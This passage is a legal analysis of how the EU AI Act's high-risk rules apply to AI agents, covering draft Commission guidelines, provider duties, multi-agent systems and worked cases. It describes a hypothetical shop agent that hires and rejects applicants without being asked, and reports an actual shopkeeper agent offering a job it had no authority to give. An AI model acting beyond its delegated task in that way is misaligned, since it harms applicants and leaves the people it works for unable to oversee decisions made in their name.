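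Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first. Lawmakers listed uses that could have severe effects, and a particular system can then leave the high-risk class through the filter if those effects are unlikely. This is a fair argument for having a list, because lawmakers make the difficult judgement about values once and in public, rather than leaving each company to decide how much weight to give non-discrimination.

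They criticise the Act for leaving companies to decide how to calculate risk. They point out that no official document, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, sets out a specific method. Providers can therefore choose whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower class, which the critics call "risk hacking". For instance, a provider could estimate the probability of harm only from harms it has observed, collect very little data, observe no harm and report a risk of zero.

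The result also depends on whether one assesses a single step or a year of steps. Suppose the recruitment agent works 250 days a year, and each of its 400 daily steps has a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone. The risk of any single step looks negligible, but the agent takes 100,000 steps a year, so about ten will probably do harm.

The May draft guidelines would largely rule out such calculations when a provider classifies a system. Gasiola and colleagues, who do not discuss the draft, read Article 6(3) as allowing providers to declassify a system that poses no significant risk in its actual application, and they treat the four conditions as indications of this. The European Commission reads the conditions as the whole test, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that harm is unlikely. The draft also addresses systems with a token human approver and systems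 split into parts. All of this depends on the final guidelines keeping the draft's wording and on the courts agreeing with it.

Self-assessment remains a problem because a provider that can no longer manipulate probability estimates can still describe an evaluation as "preparatory", and that description stands until an authority examines it. Guidelines cannot change this, because the Act itself makes the provider responsible for the assessment. Risk hacking could also return later, since the provider of a high-risk system must assess the system's risks under Article 9 and decide how to reduce them.

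The draft does not address harm that accumulates. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly while the total effect is serious. The European Commission assesses the parts of a system together to see whether they serve a listed use and influence an individual decision, but it does not assess the combined effect of many decisions. An agent could make 100,000 small choices a year about prices and suppliers, and nothing in Article 6(2) to (4) would require its provider to count them.

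## When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

Unlike the maker of a CV-ranking tool, the maker of a general-purpose agent may never have thought about recruitment, yet a customer can have the agent reading CVs within an hour of buying it. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines comes close to concluding that an agent sold for "any office task" falls under Annex III, even if its provider mentions none of the uses listed there. Article 3(12) ties a system's intended purpose to what its provider says about it, which would suggest a narrower reading.

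If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable across contexts and functions, and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. It considers everything the provider publishes or signs, from the technical documentation and usage policy to the sales material. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not prevent the system from being high-risk if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses.

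An agent advertised as able to handle any task in a business can read CVs, compare them and write rejection emails, and some small firms will obviously ask it to. Unless the provider's materials rule this out, the agent is high-risk and the provider must design it for human oversight under Article 14, even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. The Article 6(3) filter would rarely help, because an agent free to evaluate people is not confined to narrow or preparatory work.

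If the draft guidelines stand, a general-purpose agent that is marketed broadly with no excluded uses is therefore high-risk by default. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), and the law firm DAC Beachcroft expects the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

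### Whether the Act supports paragraph 12

The Act's definitions are the main difficulty for the Commission. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", and the Commission notes in paragraph 10 that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Two paragraphs later, it relies on foreseeability to bring uses within the intended purpose. A provider could fairly reply that it can foresee how customers will use a product without intending that use.

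If a provider offers an agent for any task in a business, a customer who uses it for hiring is arguably using it as advertised. Misuse means crossing a limit on use, and the provider has not set one. Foreseeability then serves only to exclude uses so remote that nobody would read them into the provider's general promise, such as dispatching ambulances with an office assistant.

The answer works less well for a provider that has promised very little. Suppose its website says only "an AI agent for teams" and shows the agent summarising documents. That description is broad because it is vague, so the case for calling the agent high-risk rests mostly on what the agent can do. The Act generally reserves capability tests for models.

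The Omnibus gives critics another argument. Its new ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent covers systems intended to produce such material and, separately, systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which that outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. Lawmakers would hardly have needed the second case if "intended" already included the foreseeable uses of a flexible system. Another recital describes a safety function as an intended purpose "determined by the provider of the system". The ban shows that lawmakers can write foreseeability into a rule when they want to, but neither passage is about Annex III, so the argument is suggestive at most.

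The Act's history can support either side. In December 2022 the Council adopted a negotiating position with special articles on general-purpose AI. They would have applied the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk one. A provider could have avoided this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion would have had to be in good faith, and it would not have counted if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse would have had to take proportionate measures to stop it.

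Paragraph 12 closely resembles that rule, which the negotiators dropped from the final Act when they replaced the Council's articles with the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission is arguably now restoring it by guideline, without the adapted requirements that would have made it easier to comply with. But the negotiators may have dropped the articles because they had found another way to regulate the companies at the top of the supply chain. If so, the removal is weak evidence of how they understood "intended purpose".

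Two surviving provisions suggest that lawmakers expected some general-purpose systems to be high-risk and others not to be. Article 25 refers to a general-purpose system "which has not been classified as high-risk", so some of them must be outside the class. Article 75(2), as adopted in 2024, requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose does not comply with the Act. That requirement would be odd if such a system could become high-risk only after a customer repurposed it.

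The text therefore leaves the point open, as Gardhouse and colleagues think. The Commission's reading is reasonable where the provider has sold the agent as able to do everything, but weaker where the provider has only been vague. A court could accept the reading in the first case and reject it in the second.

A further, practical objection is that the closed list is meant to leave out most AI systems, but paragraph 12 could make many ordinary assistants high-risk because their providers failed to write an exclusion. These could include assistants that no one uses to judge people. Providers can easily avoid this, though, by writing an exclusion.

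### Complying or excluding

A provider can keep its broad marketing and still comply, but this is harder for a general agent than for a hiring tool, because the agent's intended purpose would include every listed use that the provider has not ruled out. Marking exams, scoring credit and examining visa applications involve different data, people and errors. The provider would have to test the agent for each use and tell each kind of customer how to oversee it. Under paragraph 11, a provider whose system is meant for many contexts should already describe those contexts and leave no ambiguity about the system's scope.

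Few providers are likely to do this for all eight areas. A company could sell a general agent that excludes every listed use, and a separate recruitment edition that it takes through the full procedure. Nothing in the draft prevents this, as long as the sales material for the general edition does not show it shortlisting job candidates.

The other option is to exclude the listed uses. The European Commission requires limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. "Not for unlawful or high-risk purposes" would probably fail, since a shop owner cannot tell from it that ranking job applicants is a high-risk purpose and drafting a job advertisement may not be. An exclusion that names recruitment, staff evaluation, credit scoring and the other listed uses is much more likely to succeed. It can still fail if the vendor's other materials contradict it, for example if its website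 carries a testimonial from a customer who used the agent to recruit staff.

The large AI companies have taken a different approach in their public terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit, migration and law enforcement. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibited automated decisions with a serious effect on people's rights in fields such as employment and social welfare, unless a human supervised them. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review the output in consumer-facing uses in areas such as insurance and employment.

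These terms are sensible safety rules, but they would not work as exclusions under the draft. They allow customers to use the product for hiring if a person checks the result, and that check does not change whether the use is on the high-risk list. If anything, permitting hiring decisions with human review is evidence that hiring is an intended use. The companies revise their terms often and may have separate contracts with business customers. They could still prohibit hiring uses entirely before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

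Providers that exclude high-risk uses would then lose some customers but avoid the high-risk duties for the whole product. They would not have to change what the agent does, because paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the system and does not require the provider to make the agent refuse listed tasks. The Omnibus is more demanding about the new ban on intimate images, for which the European Union mentions refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The draft also does not repeat the Council's 2022 condition that an exclusion fails if the provider has good reason to expect misuse. If a vendor excludes hiring in every document and then learns from its usage data that one in five customers uses the agent for hiring, the draft does not clearly say whether the exclusion still applies. Its wording on foreseeable uses applies to providers that have not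 consistently limited their product, whereas this vendor has consistently excluded hiring.

### When the customer becomes the provider

If the vendor's exclusion holds, responsibility can pass to the customer under Article 25. Paragraph 14 of the draft sets out the three ways in which a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party can take on a provider's duties:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
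- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for agents. Suppose a chain of bakeries buys an agent whose terms exclude recruitment, connects it to the company's job applications and instructs it to pick ten people for interview. The chain has given the agent a purpose on the high-risk list, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not build the agent and has never seen the underlying model. It needs the risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment that a specialist software company would have prepared, and it has to make sure a person can interpret the agent's output and stop it.

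The bakery chain would need the vendor's help. Under Article 25(2), as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* summarises it, the company that first put the system on the market must cooperate closely with the new provider and make the necessary information available. But the version adopted in 2024 exempts a first provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The sentence that keeps the vendor out of the high-risk class could therefore also release it from helping a customer who ignores that sentence. This is fair to the vendor, which ruled out the use, but it leaves the bakery chain with duties it has little chance of meeting. The chain's realistic way to comply is to stop using the agent for hiring. The Omnibus has since changed the article's wording, according to *Article 25*, an online copy of the provision, so the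 2024 text is not a reliable guide to the exact limits of this duty.

The vendor's wording therefore strongly affects who carries the burden. The table shows the result if the Commission keeps paragraph 12 as drafted.

| What the provider's materials say | What the customer does with the agent | High-risk? | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do any business task | Screens job applicants | Yes | The vendor |
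| It can do any business task | Sets retail prices | Yes | The vendor |
| Listed uses are clearly excluded | Sets retail prices | No | Nobody |
| Listed uses are clearly excluded | Sets it up to screen job applicants | Yes, from then on | The customer |

Two of these customers use the agent only to set retail prices, and the only pricing that Annex III lists is for life and health insurance. Yet only one of them gets an agent built for human oversight, entirely because of differences in the vendors' paperwork. The careful vendor has fewer duties than the careless one, which is defensible if its customers respect the exclusion, since its agent is then not used to assess job applications. But Article 14 will apply to retail pricing agents mainly by accident.

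A firm that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer, so it cannot pass responsibility to anyone else. It writes the intended purpose itself, probably in an internal document that no customer will read, and there is no sales material to check that document against. If the firm describes the agent as support for "all back-office work" and hiring is part of the back office, paragraph 12 would make the agent high-risk. Adding a sentence that excludes hiring could prevent this, provided that the firm also keeps the agent away from job applications. The line between building an agent and configuring one is blurred, because many firms will take a vendor's product, write their own instructions for it and connect it to their own software. Whether that makes them providers depends on how much they change and for what purpose.

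It is also unclear what a customer has to do to "modify the intended purpose". Permanently connecting the agent to the applications inbox looks like a modification. A manager who pastes in three CVs once and asks which is best has also used the agent for a listed purpose, but it would be strange if the company had to carry out a conformity assessment first. Yet if using the agent against its terms never counts as a modification, the vendor's exclusion relieves it of the duties and nobody else takes them on. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that are meant to explain when each of the three situations arises.

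### Systems made of several agents

These questions are harder to answer when the system consists of several agents from different companies. Linked components can count as one system under paragraph 75, but the paragraph does not specify who the provider of that system is.

Suppose a retailer buys a planning agent from one company, a document reader from another and an email agent from a third. The planning agent sends CVs to the document reader, gets back a table of skills, chooses the best candidates and has the email agent reject the rest. None of the three vendors sells recruitment software. The European Commission refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which suggests that whoever configures them is the provider. The retailer configured these agents, so it would probably be the provider of the combined system.

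The suppliers would then keep their own classifications. Paragraph 76 excludes functions that are genuinely separable, go into service independently and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose. An email agent that thousands of firms use to send invoices should not become high-risk everywhere because one retailer uses it to reject applicants. The document reader is harder to classify. If it only extracts dates and job titles, it resembles the preparatory work that the Commission exempts. But if its table omits career breaks or grades skills, it affects the information the planner receives, and paragraph 76 denies the exemption to functions that "structure or feed" outputs with a material influence on the case.

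All of this assumes that a person put the chain together, but some agents can find and call on other agents while they work. If a planning agent picks a document reader from an online directory, no one has configured the combination in advance, and it may exist for only a few minutes. Under paragraph 75, linked actions count together as long as they "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". If the retailer gave the planning agent the job of hiring, that condition is met whichever agents it finds. If the retailer did not, the Commission's rule against splitting systems doesn't settle the question, because no one has split a system.

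### Who checks the classification

The AI Office will supervise many leading agents, because the same company made both the agent and its model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), its exclusive competence also covers AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. The office will receive serious incident reports from these providers and, with some exceptions, be responsible for their conformity assessments. It can demand information, inspect companies remotely or on site, and recover its costs if it establishes a breach.

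The division of work was contested in the negotiations. The Council of the EU (2026) listed it, alongside the new bans, among five political issues for a meeting with Parliament and the Commission on 28 April 2026. For general-purpose agents, the outcome gives paragraph 12 more weight than a non-binding text would usually have, because the Commission wrote the paragraph and its AI Office will supervise the companies whose agents the paragraph fits best.

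A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model stays under its national authority. Two agents built on the same model and marketed in nearly the same way could therefore have different supervisors, and one supervisor might be stricter about vague descriptions. The supervisor may also change when a customer repurposes an agent. If the bakery chain becomes the provider of the hiring system, the provider is no longer the company that made the model, so the case would presumably move from the AI Office to the national authority. That authority would have to examine an agent whose inner workings are known mainly to a company it does not supervise.

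The Commission has drafted an implementing regulation on the AI Office's procedure for such cases, but it is not yet final. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, broadly supports the draft's rules on access to the file and on limitation periods. It wants stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That protection could matter a good deal for agents, because a provider that decides its agent matches no listed use does not have to register it, and the authorities may first hear of a problem from an employee, a customer or a rejected applicant.

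The Act's advisers may also pay more attention to agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, discussed AI agents as a possible subject for their work on 16 November 2026.

### An agent told to run the shop

Suppose the owner of a gift shop buys an agent, gives it access to her email, her accounts and a few websites, and tells it to run the shop. For two months it orders stock and adjusts prices. Then her only shop assistant resigns. The agent notices that no one is scheduled for Saturdays, posts an advertisement, receives 60 applications, ranks them, rejects 55 and books five interviews. The owner learns of this when the first candidate arrives. She never asked the agent to hire anyone, but it screened job applicants, which is a use on the Act's high-risk list.

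If the vendor advertised an agent that runs a small business from end to end and excluded nothing, using it for staffing did not change its intended purpose. Staffing is an ordinary part of running a shop, so a fair reader would take the advertisement to cover it, and paragraph 12 confirms that reading. The agent was therefore high-risk from the day of the sale. The vendor should have built it so that the owner could follow and stop what it did with the job applications, and the owner, as deployer, should have had someone competent overseeing it.

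The case is difficult if the vendor clearly excluded recruitment everywhere. The agent acted outside its intended purpose, but it cannot be the party that modified that purpose, because Article 25 puts duties on distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and software is none of these. The owner is the obvious candidate. She gave an instruction whose plain meaning includes finding staff to an agent she had been told not to use for that, and she gave it the means to do so. However, "modify" suggests a deliberate act, and she wanted her shelves filled and did not think about staffing on Saturdays.

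Foreseeable misuse creates duties only for the provider of a system that is already high-risk, which must consider such misuse when it manages the system's risks. The vendor's exclusion kept the agent out of that class, so the vendor had no such duty, even though it could easily have foreseen that an agent told to run a shop would try to replace an assistant who left.

Under the present text, probably nobody changed the agent's intended purpose or had the duty to provide for oversight during the weeks when it screened applicants without the owner's knowledge. Once she finds out, the answer depends on what she does. If she stops the agent and reads the 55 rejected applications herself, she has a good argument that she never repurposed it. If she is pleased with the five candidates and lets it fill the next vacancy too, she is knowingly using it to select staff and should count as the provider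 of a high-risk system from then on.

The owner's knowledge is a poor test, because people delegate a whole area of work so that they don't have to know the details. It would also penalise an owner for checking the agent's records, since she could avoid a provider's duties by never looking. The Commission could reduce the problem in its final guidelines by treating an exclusion as coherent only if the agent keeps to it, for example by stopping and asking the owner when a task turns into recruitment. A vendor that can build an agent to run a shop can probably build in this check. The change would fit the present wording fairly well, since under paragraph 11 the provider's description should cover what the system does, and an agent that hires people does not match a description that rules out hiring.

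## Running a firm, drafting policy and allocating resources, tested against the list

Annex III doesn't list ordering stock or adjusting prices, so the gift shop's agent raised a question of classification only when it screened applicants. Larger delegations divide in much the same way. The list has no entry for running a company, writing policy or dividing a budget, so a provider has to break each of these into functions and compare them with the listed uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples that settle many of these comparisons. The other answers are inferred from the wording of the list and from the rule that it is exhaustive.

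### Twelve functions in a logistics company

A hypothetical parcel company with 600 drivers builds an agent to run its business. The company lists twelve functions in the agent's technical documentation, which removes the doubt that vague marketing would leave about what those functions are.

| Function | On the list? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks parcels and reports misrouted ones to the employee in charge | No | Draft example |
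| Allocates desks at head office | No | Draft example |
| Books business travel | No | Draft example |
| Sets delivery prices for customers | No, unless the prices affect workers' pay | Draft, note 58 |
| Assigns shifts by availability and forklift permit | No | Draft, paragraph 272 |
| Assigns shifts by punctuality and customer ratings | Yes | Draft example |
| Sets drivers' pay from their ratings and delivery times | Yes | Draft example |
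| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Draft example |
| Recommends which drivers to dismiss | Yes | Draft, paragraphs 258 and 263 |
| Compares suppliers' bids for vans and fuel | No, unless it in effect evaluates a self-employed bidder | Draft, note 44 |
| Decides which regions to serve | No | Inferred |
| Divides the capital budget between vans, depots and software | No | Inferred |

The four listed functions all concern people who work for the company or want to. The two answers based only on inference concern strategy and capital, which are decisions a board would normally make itself.

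Some of the other answers depend on details. In the European Commission's parcel example, the tool reports a problem only to the employee who has to fix it. If the company also used the tool to assess that employee, it would come under the entry for monitoring workers. Customer pricing is off the list only if it does not influence employment conditions, so an agent that sets delivery prices is probably on the list if drivers earn a share of those prices. To stay off the list, a tool that compares bids has to evaluate the proposal and not the person. This distinction is hard to draw when the bidder is a sole trader with one van, because judging the bid unreliable largely means judging its owner.

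Since one agent performs all twelve functions, the whole agent is high-risk, but the oversight duty may not extend to its purchasing or its capital budget. Paragraph 297 of the draft, which is about credit scoring, limits the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose when a system also has other purposes. If the same approach applies to agents, the company has to show that people can oversee how the agent hires, schedules, pays and dismisses, but not how it buys vans. The assessment of a broadly marketed agent would likewise cover only its listed uses. Some of the protection would still reach the other functions, since a button that stops the hiring may well stop the purchasing too.

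The company could instead build two agents, one for personnel and one for everything else. The European Commission accepts a similar division in banking. A system that a bank uses to calculate its own capital requirements is not high-risk, even if a separate credit-scoring system uses its output (paragraph 325). But the rule against splitting a system into harmless-looking parts still applies. If the operations agent passes each driver's delivery times to the personnel agent, it would be hard to argue that the operations agent is not high-risk.

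### When a decision changes the terms of someone's work

Point 4(b) covers AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of a work relationship, promotion or termination. It also covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates people at work. Read loosely, "decisions affecting terms" could include almost everything a manager does, so the European Commission sets a threshold in paragraphs 258 to 262.

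A decision is any act or omission by the employer that has material effects on the worker's contractual position or way of working. A decision formally taken by a person still counts if that person relies significantly on the system's output. A term is an element so basic that one side might not have agreed to the contract if it had been missing or different. Pay, working time, leave and rest periods are terms. Refusing a leave request or significantly changing someone's regular hours is therefore a decision affecting terms. Allocating office space is not, and neither is moving a lunch break within a shift if the total break stays the same.

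Many decisions fall between these examples. Moving a driver to a depot 40 kilometres away probably affects a term of the contract, while assigning a different van probably doesn't. Starting a shift 30 minutes earlier is harder to judge, because a driver who takes a child to school might have refused the job on those terms, while a colleague would hardly notice. The test depends on what a particular worker would have accepted, but the provider has to classify the system before it knows who the workers are.

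For task allocation, classification depends on whether the criteria are personal or neutral. Punctuality, responsiveness and performance ratings are personal (paragraph 270). Availability, a required permit and distance from the delivery address are generally neutral, as long as they do not stand in for something like nationality. In the draft's example, a retail or logistics scheduler gives the most important shifts to the workers it ranks highest, and the others may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and less predictable weeks. An agent told only to "fill the shifts reliably" could start with availability, then factor in lateness and produce much the same ranking. Its classification would then depend on whether the provider's description covered that method.

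Monitoring has no such threshold. A system that systematically rates drivers on deliveries per hour is on the list whether or not the rating affects their pay or hours (paragraph 274). The European Commission excludes monitoring done purely to ensure safety, protect company property or meet an outside legal duty. It also excludes tools that support workers and report only to them.

The answer about regions is the least certain in the table. Suppose the agent recommends leaving a region, the company closes the depot there, and 90 drivers lose their jobs. Redundancy is a form of termination under paragraph 264, and board approval would not exempt the agent if the board relied heavily on it. On that reading, a strategy agent makes decisions about termination and is high-risk.

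The narrower reading is probably right. The agent's intended purpose is to choose regions, and almost any strategic choice eventually creates or eliminates jobs, so the broad reading would turn a closed list into an open one. But this argument weakens as the agent's output affects staff more directly. An agent that recommends cutting 90 drivers at a named depot is making a termination decision, even if it is never given their names. Similarly, an agent that moves all 600 drivers to night work changes a basic term of their contracts without evaluating any of them.

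### A vending business, a café and a shop

Agents have already run small businesses that mix listed and unlisted functions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of the company's vending-machine trial, in which the agent running the shop also had a customer database, a record of what each item had cost and a browser for comparing suppliers.

Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London. One of the changes that helped most was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. The "CEO" agent was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the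 business may have made money despite the "CEO" agent.

Annex III lists none of this work. Even so, Anthropic gave the agent no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. The company chose this oversight because it was experimenting with an agent that ran the shop unreliably. A firm with more confidence in its agent could drop the check without breaching Article 14.

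People also caught mistakes that the agents had missed. The shopkeeper and its CEO were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone. In the EU, the offer would have taken the shopkeeper from shopkeeping, which is not on the high-risk list, into recruitment, which is listed and under paragraph 246 lasts until the parties conclude a contract. But hiring was not part of its job, so classifying it would have raised the same difficulty as in the gift shop case.

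Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, later let agents recruit staff. Euronews (2026) reports that it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which secured the permits, designed the menu, found the suppliers and hired the baristas. An Andon Labs employee said that Mona worked out for itself that someone needed to make the coffee. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the café's lead agent screened the CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

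Sweden is in the EU, so the list applies directly. Screening and choosing baristas falls under point 4(a), while the permits, the menu and the suppliers do not match any listed use. Andon Labs seems to be both provider and deployer, since it built the system and runs the café with it. Lichtenberg reports that the company's co-founder said at a conference in June 2026 that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. That inspection does not test compliance with Article 14, which will not apply before December 2027.

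Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. At an ordinary café, the baristas' jobs would depend as much on the menu and purchasing as on hiring, but of these, the high-risk list covers only hiring.

Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna dealt with a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the recommendation and carried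 it out.

In the EU, this use would be on the list on two grounds, because tracking punctuality is monitoring of behaviour and the dismissal is a termination. Human review would not take it off the list if the reviewers relied significantly on Luna's recommendation. The case also supports the human oversight duty, because an agent that loses track of its own rules needs someone with the records and the authority to correct it. The shop's workers had further protection because, according to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

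### Drafting laws and policy

The entries in point 8 are much narrower than its heading, "administration of justice and democratic processes", and do not mention lawmaking. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and similar uses by bodies that settle disputes out of court. Point 8(b) covers AI intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one.

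For courts, the European Commission separates legal reasoning from administration. A system is high-risk if it drafts decisions in small claims, or if it analyses the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply. The entry does not cover keyword search engines or systems that transcribe hearings, remove names from judgments or assign cases to judges by workload. It also excludes software for a party's own lawyers, because they do not act on behalf of the court (paragraph 416). Out of court, the entry applies only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It therefore generally covers arbitration but not mediation that ends in a voluntary, non-binding agreement.

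For elections, a system is high-risk only if it is intended to affect people's choice or turnout and people are directly exposed to its output. A chatbot that argues for a candidate, a tool that targets political advertisements and an app that recommends the party closest to a voter's views all meet both conditions. Software that schedules rallies or predicts who will donate is excluded as campaign logistics. The European Commission also treats selecting a campaign's topics as logistics, which is lenient, since a party's choice of topics may affect the result more than the placement of an advertisement. Software that monitors the bills and amendments elected officials submit is also excluded, because its purpose is to inform.

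None of these entries covers drafting a law or a ministry's policy, and the draft gives no example of it. The conclusion that such drafting is not high-risk is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one because the list is exhaustive. On this reading, the list covers a tool that drafts the judgment in a €500 dispute but not one that drafts the statute governing all such disputes.

Governments have begun to use AI for this kind of work:

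- In August 2025, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson of Sweden told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion.
- The UK government announced in May 2025 that Consult, a tool built by its own AI unit, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes.
- The United Arab Emirates approved a new office in April 2025 that is to use AI to help write laws and to propose changes to existing ones.

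Advising a prime minister, summarising public opinion for officials and drafting legislation match no use on the high-risk list. Only the Swedish case is inside the EU, but the same would be true in any member state. The chatbots could still be high-risk if their providers marketed them for broad use without excluding any uses, but that would not depend on what the prime minister asked them.

These uses also differ in how much they delegate, but the list treats them alike. Kristersson described asking for a second opinion, which leaves the decision with him. Consult determines how officials first see what the public wrote, and if it merged a minority objection into a larger theme, officials might never notice the objection. Drafting can delegate the most, because whoever writes the first version of a law settles hundreds of details that a minister will not read closely.

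Human review is a weak reason for leaving policy work off the list. Ministers sign policies, and parliaments debate and vote on bills, but human review does not change the classification of listed uses. A better reason is that a law usually harms a particular person only when someone applies it, and the list already includes several of the systems that apply laws, for instance in benefit offices and courts. This reason covers an official's error in a single case, but not the harm from a badly designed rule that officials apply correctly to everyone.

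Some cases under point 8(b) are less clear. Influencing the outcome of an election can include redrawing constituency boundaries (paragraph 439), but voters don't see a mapping tool's output the way they see an advertisement, so it might fail the condition on direct exposure. A neutral boundary commission would also say that it does not intend to influence the outcome. The entry requires a link to an election or referendum, so a ministry's chatbot that promotes a pension reform when no vote is due is probably not on the list, even if a party's chatbot with the same script would be during a campaign.

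### Allocating money, care and emergency crews

Under point 5(a), AI is high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission reads this broadly, to include systems that recommend whether to pay someone unemployment benefit, systems that rank applicants for social housing, and chatbots that answer a case handler's legal questions about a particular application. It also counts tools that flag applications for a fraud check, even though a person then takes over, because the flag can delay or stop the payment.

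The entry covers only natural persons and only benefits, so it excludes a system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement. It also excludes tax remission, because remission is not a benefit or service as such, even where it supports people financially (paragraph 289). The distinction makes little difference to a household that needs €1,000, since the state can either pay that sum as a benefit or not collect it as tax, but the entry covers only the payment.

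The European Commission lists as high-risk an AI system that distributes limited hours of home care among eligible people. Suppose a city has 1,000 such people and 10,000 hours a week, and one AI system divides the hours among them. That system needs human oversight under Article 14. A second system plans the city's budget and moves money from home care to road repairs, so that only 8,000 hours remain. The average person loses two hours a week, which may be more than they would have lost through any mistake by the first system, but dividing a budget between programmes is not a listed use.

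This last step is again an inference. It rests on the draft's description of eligibility as an assessment of a person against criteria set beforehand (paragraph 290), and a budget helps to set those criteria. Someone could still argue that cutting the total "reduces" a service under point 5(a). A system that cut each person's hours by a fifth to fit the new total would be on the list, because it would change individual awards.

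Public procurement is not on the high-risk list. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama of Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said that it would take over decisions on public tenders. The Act does not yet apply in Albania, which is a candidate for EU membership. If a member state did the same, the evaluation of tenders would fall outside the employment entry under note 44, with the usual exception for self-employed bidders, and no other entry covers public contracts. An AI system could therefore award hospital construction contracts without being high-risk, although a system that processes a patient's application for long-term care would be high-risk.

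In the private sector, the listed allocations also concern individuals. Point 5(b) covers assessments of people's creditworthiness for mortgages, consumer loans and services such as housing or electricity, but not for premium credit cards or loans to buy securities. A system that only sets the price of credit is not covered, even if it uses a credit score from another system (paragraph 300). Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. An agent that decides how a bank divides its lending between homebuyers and property developers is not on the list, because it does not assess borrowers.

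The Act treats emergency services differently. Under point 5(d), a system that classifies 112 calls by urgency is high-risk, and so is one that recommends where to send crews to contain a wildfire, although it evaluates no individual. A general forecast of how fires may spread is not listed. According to the European Commission, a tool that interprets weather data to help plan where to put crews in advance matches the entry, but the filter exempts it as preparatory work if human analysts and the commander then evaluate and confirm the priorities. The entry does not cover estimating how long patients will take to heal so that a hospital can plan its beds.

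### Critical infrastructure

An agent that runs part of a power grid or a water supply affects far more people than one that ranks job applicants. Point 2 of Annex III covers such agents only when they are safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission requires the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting dangerous behaviour, preventing or limiting damage, or supervising another safety system. Point 2 does not cover systems that only make the infrastructure cheaper or more efficient (paragraph 181), or those used solely for cybersecurity.

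Under this test, a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic are both high-risk. A system that forecasts demand to optimise the electricity grid is not high-risk. The draft also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances for the next 15 minutes under a worker's supervision. It states that an error could mislead the market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but that there is no direct link between the system and the harm.

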